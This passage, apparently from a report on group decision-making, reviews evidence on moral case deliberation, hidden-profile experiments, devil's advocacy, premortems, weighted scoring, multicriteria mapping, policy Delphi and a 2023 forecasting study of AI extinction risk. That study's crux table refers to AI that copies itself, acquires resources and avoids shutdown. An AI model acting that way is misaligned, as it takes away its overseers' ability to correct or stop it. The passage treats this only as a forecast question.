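Lind reports that one session raises moral competence more than a year of good school lessons. He measures this with his own test, in which people rate arguments for and against their opinion and score higher if they judge the arguments by moral quality instead of by whether they agree. Because he designed the test and registered the method as a trademark, independent studies would be more convincing. Jedličková (2025), in *Ethical decision-making in academic contexts*, used the method with 17 doctoral students of applied ethics, and their average score rose from 38.07 to 46.84 out of 100. The study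 had no control group, and the students took the first test only in the academic year after the discussions had begun. They had also spent months practising a task very similar to the test, so a higher score does not show that they would make better decisions at work.

### Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure

Studies of moral case deliberation have measured whether participants were satisfied with it, whether they discussed the case well, and whether anything changed afterwards. The results are most favourable on satisfaction.

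The largest body of data comes from Dutch prisons, where 16 teams used the dilemma method between 2017 and 2020. Each team was due to hold ten sessions, and staff filled in 871 forms immediately after 131 of the sessions. On average, they rated the results for their work 7.4 out of 10, and rated both insight into the case and understanding of their colleagues' views 3.9 out of 5.

Staff were less positive about putting the insights into practice than about the sessions themselves. After the whole series, 22% of those who answered were satisfied with how they had done this, 14% were dissatisfied and 58% were neutral. Both sets of forms record what staff thought, so they can't show whether anyone made different decisions at work.

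The two sets of results are compatible, because a guard can understand a colleague better after a good conversation and still work in much the same way a year later. Some participants said they were disappointed because other people had changed nothing after the series. The forms that participants fill in as they leave should therefore count only as evidence that the method produces a worthwhile conversation.

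A randomised trial in intensive care also had discouraging results. Richtlijnendatabase's *Veiligheidscultuur*, a Dutch guideline on safety culture, summarises the trial, in which Kok and colleagues compared three units that held sessions at least once a month with three that did not. The estimated effect on team climate was 0.03 (95% confidence interval -0.07 to 0.12), and organisational culture differed little or not at all. The guideline rates the certainty of these findings as low. Control units could still ask for a session, and the trial ran from January 2020 to October 2021, when the pandemic probably affected the mood of intensive care teams more than monthly sessions could. The guideline still suggests that units consider the method, but warns that when attendance is voluntary, the same people tend to come each time.

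### Did people discuss the case better?

Team climate is a rather indirect measure of a method meant to improve argument. Kremer, Spreen and colleagues (2025), in *Does facilitation improve moral case deliberation quality?*, examined the discussions themselves. Three treatment teams in a high-security psychiatric hospital each discussed moral decisions six times. One team kept to its usual format in all six meetings. The other two each held two ordinary meetings and four with a trained facilitator, who followed a stepwise plan other than the dilemma method.

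The researchers filmed the meetings, and 54 students rated the recordings for variety of arguments, critical engagement, moral focus and structure. The facilitated meetings scored higher on all four. These ratings are stronger evidence than participants' own opinions because the raters had no stake in the meetings' success.

However, the comparison included only three teams, and the two facilitated teams improved in different ways over time. The students could presumably see when someone was guiding the group, and a meeting that follows a stepwise plan will look more structured almost by definition, so the improvements in variety and critical engagement are more interesting than any improvement in structure. We also can't tell from this comparison how much was due to the facilitator and how much to the plan.

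### What happened afterwards

*Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* (Haan, van Gurp and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 empirical papers and described the evidence of actual impact as limited. This is partly because researchers usually rely on participants' own reports. Even the questionnaire designed for this field, presented in *Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action*, asks participants whether they made a decision and whether they based it on moral considerations. Someone can answer yes to both even if the deliberation didn't change their decision.

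The study by de Snoo-Trimp and colleagues is more informative because it followed particular cases. The researchers chose eight of about 80 sessions in one institution and interviewed 22 participating professionals, mostly two to seven months later. Many said they understood their colleagues better and talked more openly. Interviewees from four of the eight sessions said they had acted differently afterwards, particularly towards clients' relatives.

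Participants reported acting differently after four of the sessions, but only two of those sessions had ended with practical plans. In the other two, staff changed their approach although they had left with only an intention. Sessions may therefore work partly by changing how people see a situation. Two more sessions ended with practical plans but were not among those after which people reported acting differently. Plans are not always carried out, and one participant asked, "But why has nothing yet been done then?", despite having valued the conversation.

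It was harder to tell whether clients were better off. Two people who attended the same session disagreed about whether it had made any difference to the client. Two sessions led to decisions against drastic steps, such as moving someone out of their home, but some participants thought these steps had never been realistic. The researchers had hoped to interview clients and relatives too, but spoke only to professionals. Staff had often not told relatives about a session, because they feared making a bad relationship worse or wanted to agree among themselves first.

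In at least one clearly reported case, a session changed the team's decision. A participant quoted in *Dealing with Moral Challenges in Treatment of Transgender Children and Adolescents* described a patient aged 17 and a half who was due to receive puberty suppression under the protocol for adolescents. After a session, the team prescribed nothing for the time being and let the patient start hormones at 18 under the adult protocol. This case doesn't show how often sessions change decisions or whether the new decision was better.

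### Practice with AI cases

The closest experience with AI comes from training. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, published in October 2026, draws on eleven pilot sessions with more than 400 people, most of them students. The cases were invented but realistic. In one, a panicking user asks a chatbot to keep the conversation private, and the group must decide whether the chatbot should alert someone, such as a parent or doctor, and whether it should tell the user. In another, a self-driving taxi blocks an ambulance for two minutes while picking up an elderly patient at a hospital entrance.

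In the longer exercises, participants could propose at most eight measures to improve a system, though many wanted to propose dozens. The limit had a similar effect to the "despite" prompt, because people had to say what they would leave out.

Participants found it hard to identify conflicts between ethical requirements, and the trainers moved that task to the end, after people had chosen their measures. In the dilemma method, participants formulate the conflict near the beginning. The difference makes sense, because Marian already felt torn when she came to the meeting, while nobody had yet worried about the imaginary taxi. A team discussing a product that doesn't exist yet may likewise have to work out some details before it can see what is in conflict.

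Beginners often took extreme positions, such as that nobody should build a system that carries a risk of bias. Some simply followed the most experienced person in their group, which is another reason to have people write first. The trainers recommend asking participants what would change their judgement. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasons and others did not, and the paper advises facilitators to be comfortable with that. These are trainers' observations, as the researchers did not measure what participants learned.

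A team can get closer to the original method by using a decision of its own. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in CAR-T Treatment* (2026), on a cancer therapy that uses modified immune cells, notes that sessions can take place before a decision or look back on one. A past decision is easier to start with, because someone in the room remembers what it was like to make it and the group already knows some of the consequences.

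## Does assigning someone to argue against a plan produce real disagreement?

Marian already felt torn when she presented Harry's case, and her colleagues disagreed with one another. In a release committee, everyone may seem to favour the same plan. One remedy is to assign someone to oppose it. Experiments have generally found that this leads to better plans than simply seeking consensus. Although a chairman can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, a colleague who does so changes how a group thinks more than an assigned opponent does.

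### Why groups keep quiet

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger frees other people from that power, even if the challenger is wrong.

Rank is a more practical reason people stay silent. In the games that Widder and colleagues observed, employees spoke more freely partly because most were playing without their managers.

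People who are willing to speak can still leave out what matters, because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three colleagues must decide whether to release an AI tutor for schools. The table below follows a pattern from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

| Member | Reasons to release | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Good test results; demand from schools; low running costs | No manual for teachers; mistakes in long lessons |
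| Ben | Good test results; demand from schools; low running costs | No manual for teachers; a data contract about to expire |
| Chloe | Good test results; demand from schools; low running costs | No manual for teachers; pupils who get round the filter |

Each of the three members knows three reasons to release the tutor and two to wait, so each arrives in favour of release. Together, they know the same three reasons to release it but four to wait. If all the reasons matter equally, the group should wait.

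Suppose each member has an even chance of mentioning any reason they know. A reason that all three know goes unmentioned only if all three omit it, so it has a 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8, chance of coming up. A reason known to one member has a 1/2 chance. On average, the members will hear about 2.6 reasons to release (3 × 7/8) and about 2.4 reasons to wait (7/8 + 3 × 1/2). The case for release will therefore sound stronger, even though it is weaker and nobody has concealed anything. If members mentioned 80% of what they knew, they would on average hear more reasons to wait than to release.

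In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points, although the group together had all eight. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

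Discussion rarely overturned members' initial preferences. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winning option had the most supporters at the start or tied for the most. Stasser and Titus attribute this partly to a second bias, which the calculation above leaves out: people are more likely to mention information that supports the option they already prefer.

A financial incentive doesn't seem to be enough to make groups choose well. Most groups in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* had one and still chose the inferior option. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that three-person groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

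### When members disagree beforehand

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start. They gave some groups information that favoured two different inferior candidates, and other groups information that favoured just one. Of the groups with two favoured candidates, 12% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups with one. The difference was not statistically significant.

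Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea again with a better design. Students played a committee hiring an airline pilot. They studied the four candidates and privately wrote down whom they preferred before joining groups of three. The experimenters used these preferences to assign the groups, so they knew which groups really disagreed.

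| Members before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Agreed on the same inferior candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

The third row is the most interesting for a release committee, because nobody in those groups was right at first, yet they found the best candidate more often than the groups that agreed. Disagreement kept people talking longer (about 26 minutes against 15), and groups that disagreed mentioned more of the available information (71% against 54%). One group whose members agreed picked its candidate without mentioning any facts.

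The experimenters could not assign people to groups fully at random because they had to work with the preferences people had. Someone who spotted the best candidate from partial information may also have been unusually perceptive, which could have contributed to the 62%. The students had no bosses in the room, so the experiment offers little evidence about the effects of rank.

The experimental tasks also had a correct answer, and participants knew there was one. According to *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups may overlook less when they believe a task has a demonstrably correct answer. Few people would believe this about a contested release. The experiments are therefore good evidence that disagreement brings out facts, but they did not test whether it brings out value conflicts.

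### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

When nobody disagrees with a plan, an organiser can assign someone to argue against it, a method called devil's advocacy. Suppose a bank wants an AI system to decide on small loans. One team writes a plan and states the assumptions behind it, for example that rejected customers will complain if the system makes a mistake. A second person or team attacks the plan and its assumptions but doesn't have to propose anything better. The first team revises the plan, and the two sides repeat the exchange until the plan survives the criticism or the bank drops it.

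In dialectical inquiry, the second team also has to build its own plan. It starts by reversing the first team's assumptions. For example, it might assume that most rejected customers never complain, so the bank won't find out about its mistakes. It might then propose that the system may approve loans but only a person may reject them. The teams then debate the assumptions and write a joint plan based on the ones they agree on. This requires a second team, but it gives the bank an alternative plan, which a devil's advocate does not.

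Most of the evidence on the two methods comes from business exercises. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that both produced better recommendations than a consensus approach, in which members discuss the problem freely until they agree. One explanation, from Schweiger and Sandberg's *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989), is that both methods seem to help groups make better use of their members. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members had on average.

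Other comparisons have found similar results. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises earlier work as finding that both methods did better than relying on expert advice without any conflict.

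It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. The 1986 experiment found that dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, though the groups with a devil's advocate took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a management game with business students and experienced managers, favoured dialectical inquiry for a company's long-term position. Participants were also more satisfied with it than with the other approaches, contrary to earlier experiments. An organiser can probably choose by asking whether the group needs criticism of its plan or an alternative to it.

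A more serious problem is that both methods add an opponent and also make the group write down its assumptions and go through them in order. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues point out that this structure might account for the improvement. Researchers could separate its effect from the opponent's only by including consensus groups that also listed and reviewed their assumptions.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

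Nemeth's experiments kept the arguments the same and changed only whether the dissenter meant them. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one about how much compensation to award. Each participant read arguments that the experimenters had written but presented as coming from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

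*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison of assigned and sincere dissent, in which the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of further support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment counted and rated the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate whether participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real opinion.

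Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, people closer to those on a release committee. They worked in groups of three that either agreed beforehand or had one member who really disagreed, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, because a group that feels sure of its choice has little reason to look for evidence against it.

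In the interview, Nemeth says the same argument would work less well from an assigned advocate because a listener can't really argue with someone who is pretending. If a colleague sincerely fears that a product will hurt children, a reply has to change her mind, whereas an advocate's objection needs only a polite answer. The group may then feel it has dealt with the matter and become more confident than before.

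Before the Meeting suggests a way around this called *conviction by proxy*, in which a facilitator reads out a doubt submitted by a real but unnamed member. The author assumes that listeners resist an assigned advocate because they sense insincerity, and that a sincere doubt would avoid this problem. But insincerity may not be the reason, since the advocate in Nemeth's experiment did worse than a sincere dissenter even when participants knew that she believed what she was arguing. Perhaps the assignment itself makes an objection sound like part of the procedure. An anonymous doubt is not assigned, so the idea could still work, but it needs a test.

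Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding that devil's advocacy doesn't work. Varol's reason is that groups with an appointed advocate show little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. But Nemeth's experiments measured individuals' thoughts and solutions, whereas the business exercises measured the quality of a group's plan. The opponents in those exercises examined a group's assumptions in detail, and the group had to respond. Having an advocate only state a contrary position, as in the compensation case, is a much weaker version of the method.

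The comparison with sincere dissent can also mislead a manager. In Nemeth's experiments, the sincere dissenter always spoke, because the experimenters had written the lines. In a company, someone who sincerely disagrees may say nothing for fear of losing their job, and the alternative to assigned dissent is then no dissent at all. Nobody can hold the objections against an assigned advocate, who can even use the role as cover for objections they privately share. The experiments did not measure this protection, so its practical value is a matter of judgement.

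### The premortem

In a premortem the whole group looks for flaws, so nobody has to be the opponent. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method, which takes about an hour. The steps below combine *The Pre‐Mortem*, a National Weather Service training sheet based on Klein's 2003 book, with Collins's summary in *The premortem*.

1. The team makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed completely. The failure is so embarrassing that team members no longer speak to one another.
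3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite.
4. Members take turns to read out one reason, starting with the project manager, until they have gone through all the lists.
5. The project manager uses the combined list to improve the plan.

Collins retells Klein's case of a team developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would not run properly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

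Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%, usually wrongly. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Collins points out that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's 2007 article misreported the finding as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly. A later health study, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, repeats a version of the error.

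Later experiments tested the whole premortem exercise. Collins, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu, under five conditions. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after students suggested improvements. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students assessing a plan for handling a security breach. Imagining that the plan had succeeded did not lower confidence in this way.

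Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and a committee could also lose confidence in a good plan. The experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016), which Collins also summarises, is more useful because it assessed the risks people found. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. An expert panel that did not know which technique each team had used judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams had. The premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the historical project on which the exercise was based.

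In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people in which a premortem reduced overconfidence but made participants more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They did no more than the other groups to improve their results. Most worked alone on personal matters such as sports predictions and health goals, so a product team might behave differently. But a release committee could still fill its list of causes with reckless users, hostile journalists and unscrupulous competitors. A facilitator can guard against this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the team could have prevented.

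The premortem also assumes that the group agrees on what failure would be. This is reasonable for a torpedo fuse. But with an AI companion for lonely people, one member might imagine that nobody used it, and another that people used it so much they stopped seeing their friends. If the facilitator asks members to describe the failure before they explain it, this kind of difference will show at the start.

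### Finding the people who disagree

The easiest way to find sincere dissent is to ask people privately what they prefer before anyone speaks, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did to form their groups. A committee that already collects private rankings could also ask each member for one relevant fact that the others may not know. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, summarising a 2004 review, reports that people mention more of what only they know if someone has told them to recall relevant information before the meeting.

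If the answers differ, the committee already has dissenters and doesn't need to appoint any. The chairman can first ask supporters of the least popular option for their reasons while the others listen. If the answers are all the same, the committee can look for dissenters elsewhere in the organisation or outside it, such as an engineer who asked to leave the project or a customer who cancelled a trial. Dissenters can be useful even if they are wrong, as the groups with no supporter of the best pilot showed.

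The leader should usually give an opinion last, since a preference from the most powerful person makes unanimity more likely. None of the experiments described here tested this rule, which is based on what is known about conformity and rank. Klein's instruction that the project manager read out the first reason for failure serves the same purpose, even though the manager speaks first. Naming a flaw in her own plan makes it safer for others to do so, whereas opening with her preferred option would make it riskier.

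If the committee finds no one who disagrees, an assigned opponent is still better than none. The business exercises suggest giving the job to a small team with time to study the plan's assumptions, and requiring a reply to each objection. Role reversal, in which supporters argue the other side, would spread the work more widely. The chairman should ask the opponents afterwards which objections they believe, because those deserve more of the committee's time.

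Candour may conflict with keeping a record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, kept theirs to a trusted group with nothing in writing. They feared that a leak would undermine support for the strategy, and that some participants would use the exercise to weaken it. But without a record, nobody can check later whether the committee dealt with an objection. One compromise is to record the reasons and the replies to them without names, unless a dissenter wants the objection on record through one of the organisation's formal channels.

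## How can disagreement about values be told apart from disagreement about facts?

When committee members disagree, the committee needs to find out whether they expect different things or want different things. Their arguments rarely make this clear, because someone who opposes a release will usually say both that the danger is large and that it matters more than the benefits. It helps to have members write down what they expect to happen separately from how much they care about it. Separating the two is easy in an example with invented numbers but harder in real groups, partly because many factual disagreements about AI concern things that nobody can observe for years.

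### Weights and ratings

Suppose Priya and Owen have to decide whether to release an AI model that helps laboratories design medicines but could also help someone make a poison. They can release it to everyone, release it in stages starting with vetted laboratories, or withhold it. They judge each option by how much it benefits patients and how well it prevents harm.

In a simple weighted model, each of them rates every option from 0 to 100 on both criteria. They also give each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An option's score is the sum, over all the criteria, of weight times rating:

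score = (weight of benefit × benefit rating) + (weight of harm prevention × harm prevention rating)

The ratings express beliefs about what would happen, and the weights express values. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes the same calculation as a way to rank options using weights that reflect people's preferences.

Priya gives benefit a weight of 0.8 and harm prevention 0.2. Owen does the reverse. They agree on all the ratings.

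| Option | Benefit | Harm prevention | Priya's score | Owen's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | 84 | 36 | 60 |
| Staged release | 60 | 70 | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| Withholding | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Priya and Owen rank the options in opposite orders even though they hold the same beliefs. Their disagreement is purely about values, so no test of the model could resolve it.

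Staged release has the highest average, though neither of them prefers it. It may be a good compromise, but a chairman who saw only the averages might think the committee wanted it. With these ratings, staged release comes first for anyone who gives benefit a weight between 1/3 and 5/9 (about 0.56). Priya's weight is 0.8, so she would have to change her mind considerably before she preferred staged release.

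Now suppose both give the two criteria equal weight but disagree about the model's safeguards. Priya thinks they will stop nearly all misuse and rates full release 90 on harm prevention. Owen thinks users will get around them and rates it 20. Full release then scores 95 for Priya and 60 for Owen, while staged release scores 65 for both.

Evidence could settle this dispute without them agreeing on an exact rating. Full release scores the same as staged release if full release is rated 30 for harm prevention, so they only need to find out whether the true rating is above or below 30.

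### Swapping beliefs

As a simple test, each person can keep their own weights and recalculate the scores using the other's ratings. When Priya and Owen weigh the criteria the same way, each switches sides when using the other's ratings, so their disagreement is factual. When they differ only in their weights, swapping ratings changes nothing, so their disagreement is about values.

Most disputes involve both values and facts. Suppose Priya and Owen keep their original weights but also disagree about how well the safeguards work. With Priya's weights, full release scores 98 on her own ratings and 84 on Owen's, so she would choose it either way. With Owen's weights, it scores 36 on his own ratings and 92 on hers. Withholding scores 80, so he would choose full release only if he accepted her ratings. If tests show that the safeguards work as well as Priya thinks, she and Owen will agree despite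 their different values. If Owen is right about the safeguards, they will still disagree, and someone will have to choose between their priorities.

It is therefore worth doing the swap in both directions, and testing the safeguards even though the committee also has a value conflict. Members can also do the swap without numbers. The facilitator might ask Owen, "If you were as confident in the safeguards as Priya is, would you still withhold the model?" He may need to think before he knows the answer, and he may have tactical reasons not to give it.

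### Where the model breaks down

Some people refuse to trade one value for another. A third member might believe that nobody may expose strangers to a deadly risk without their consent. Giving this principle a weight of 0.9 would misrepresent it, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. It is better to treat it as a condition that rules out options before anyone calculates a score. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) also treats principles separately from criteria. The facilitator can still ask whether the refusal is absolute. Someone who would accept a risk of one in a billion has a threshold, and the committee can discuss where it lies.

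Weights also mean little until people know what the ends of the scale stand for. Priya may give benefit less weight if a rating of 100 means ten lives saved than if it means ten thousand.

A more difficult problem is that ratings contain value judgements. In British field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops that tolerate weedkiller, GM oilseed rape and beet were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties, while GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred crops that also tolerate weedkiller. Two people could accept all the data and still rate the GM crops differently because they were comparing them with different alternatives. Stirling and Mayer, in *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, regard this as a legitimate but not purely scientific debate. They also ask who decides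 what counts as harm, who counts as harmed, and whether the question is "Is this safe?" or "What would be safest?"

Owen's rating of 20 has the same problem. He may be comparing full release with a world in which nobody has such a model, while Priya assumes that a competitor will soon publish one. Before they argue about the number, they should each write down what they are measuring and what they are comparing it with. If their ratings match once they use the same comparison, they already agreed about the safeguards, and the committee needs to decide which comparison to use.

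### Multicriteria mapping

Multicriteria mapping applies the weighted model to real disputes without requiring a common set of criteria. The STEPS Centre dates it to a 1997 project on GM foods involving industry, government, academics and campaigning organisations. In the pilot study reported in *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001), people with different positions in the British debate compared ways of producing oilseed rape with and without GM crops.

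An interviewer takes each participant through four steps. The times come from the manual.

1. The participant reviews a list of core options and may redefine them or add others (10 to 20 minutes).
2. The participant chooses criteria for judging the options (10 to 20 minutes).
3. The participant gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion and explains the reasons (60 to 90 minutes).
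4. The participant gives each criterion a weight (10 to 20 minutes).

The interview takes about two to three hours, including an introduction and a closing discussion. Participants can return to earlier steps, according to the University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping*.

The pairs of scores separate a person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Suppose Owen, still weighing the criteria equally, rates full release at 20 on harm prevention if things go badly and 60 if they go well. Full release then totals 60 to 80, against 65 for staged release, so his first choice depends on something he is unsure of, and he has a reason to want more tests. If his range were 10 to 25 and Priya's 80 to 95, each would be confident, and they would disagree with each other. *Unpacking sustainabilities in diverse transition contexts*, which used the method in workshops on solar power and urban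 transport in India and Thailand, calls these "uncertainties within and ambiguities between" perspectives.

Because people set the weights last, they commit to beliefs about each option before they say what matters most. But the software also shows them the resulting ranking, so they can justify a choice they have already made by adjusting the weights until it comes first. The recorded reasons offer some protection, since an interviewer can ask why a weight has changed.

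Expert committees usually emphasise what their members have in common, but Stirling and Mayer conclude from the pilot that members can disagree radically about which issues a risk assessment should include and prioritise. A release committee that starts with a standard list of risks would miss this kind of disagreement. The pilot is weaker evidence that the method improves decisions. Its developers concluded that the method was feasible and promising, but that doesn't show that regulators chose better with the resulting maps than they would have without them.

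### The policy Delphi

Multicriteria mapping takes hours of an interviewer's time for each participant. A policy Delphi uses questionnaires instead, and participants respond anonymously to one another's reasons. In an ordinary Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually to reach a consensus. Murray Turoff introduced the policy version in 1969 to produce the strongest possible opposing views. He thought policy issues had no experts, only informed advocates and referees, and that the decision-maker needed their arguments more than a consensus.

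Between ten and fifty people take part, often before a smaller committee meets. The organisers list the obvious options and the participants add others. They vote on the options, give their reasons, rate one another's reasons and vote again, over three to five rounds. They can decline to judge an item but can't give a neutral answer, because Turoff wanted them to think until they had a position.

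Participants rate options for desirability and feasibility, and arguments for importance and confidence, which roughly separates values from facts. Two people may agree that a staged release is feasible but disagree about whether it is desirable, or accept that an argument is true but disagree about whether it matters. However, someone may call a release undesirable because they expect it to cause harm, which is partly a factual belief. Turoff acknowledged that the method would distinguish disagreements about consequences from conflicts of interests only if the organisers designed it to.

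In an early exercise in San Mateo County, California, about 80 people voted on options for the county government. The votes showed where they agreed, but the organisers didn't explore why they disagreed. But in a 1970 exercise on American civil defence, participants had to choose between "should" and "should not" on some issues and develop the strongest arguments for each side. They produced about eight times as much material as the organisers had sent them, so a committee that copies the method needs someone with time to edit the answers.

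Anonymity protects participants, though in a committee of six their writing style may give them away. Turoff also noticed that people with strong views often begin by assuming that their opponents have misunderstood the problem. They explain it again, and start to consider the other side's arguments carefully only when it still disagrees in the third round. Some groups began in agreement and ended in disagreement because the issue was less simple than they had thought. These are a practitioner's observations, but they are a reason not to stop after two rounds.

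### An eight-week search for cruxes

To find out which of their disagreements matter, people have to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would settle the dispute. The most thorough attempt to do this for AI is an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents look for cruxes together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 discussing whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

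Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were concerned about AI and included safety researchers. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030.

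The researchers' measure of a crux accounts for how likely the event is. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7%. This is a fairly good crux for her because both outcomes are plausible and either would change her estimate. An event that would sharply raise her estimate but has almost no chance of happening is a poor crux, because she will probably learn nothing from waiting for it.

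After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that an event would happen by 2030, and its median forecasts of catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't. The medians were calculated separately, so they don't combine exactly.

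| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Forecast if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their view of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their view of the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
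| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Government requires tests before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find the abilities in the first row. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%. For individuals, the answer to the most useful question was typically 5% to 10% as useful as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

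A large disagreement need not be a crux. The concerned group thought compulsory testing before deployment was very likely and the sceptics thought it unlikely, but knowing who was right would not have changed the median forecast in either group. Participants may still have thought testing was useful, because a law requiring it might reduce the risk and also be a sign that AI had become more dangerous, and the forecasts don't separate the two effects.

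One of the best cruxes for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Deferring to them can be reasonable, because a respected colleague who changes sides has probably learned something. But in a release committee, it could leave every member waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

Arithmetic explains some of the lack of movement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A confident person therefore can't name a likely event that would change their mind much.

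The dispute was also largely about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. This gap reflected a disagreement about evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. A disagreement about how to weigh evidence is neither a value conflict nor a factual question that a test could answer before a release.

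These forecasts record what 22 people thought in spring 2023, and the concerned participants came largely through recommendations from the project's funder. Some short-term forecasts from that period have proved wrong. In a related tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

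### Arguments about three AI risks

Few organisations can ask 22 people to argue for two months. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find the sources of disagreement in what people had already said in public. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and then to compare optimists with pessimists and look for where their reasoning diverged.

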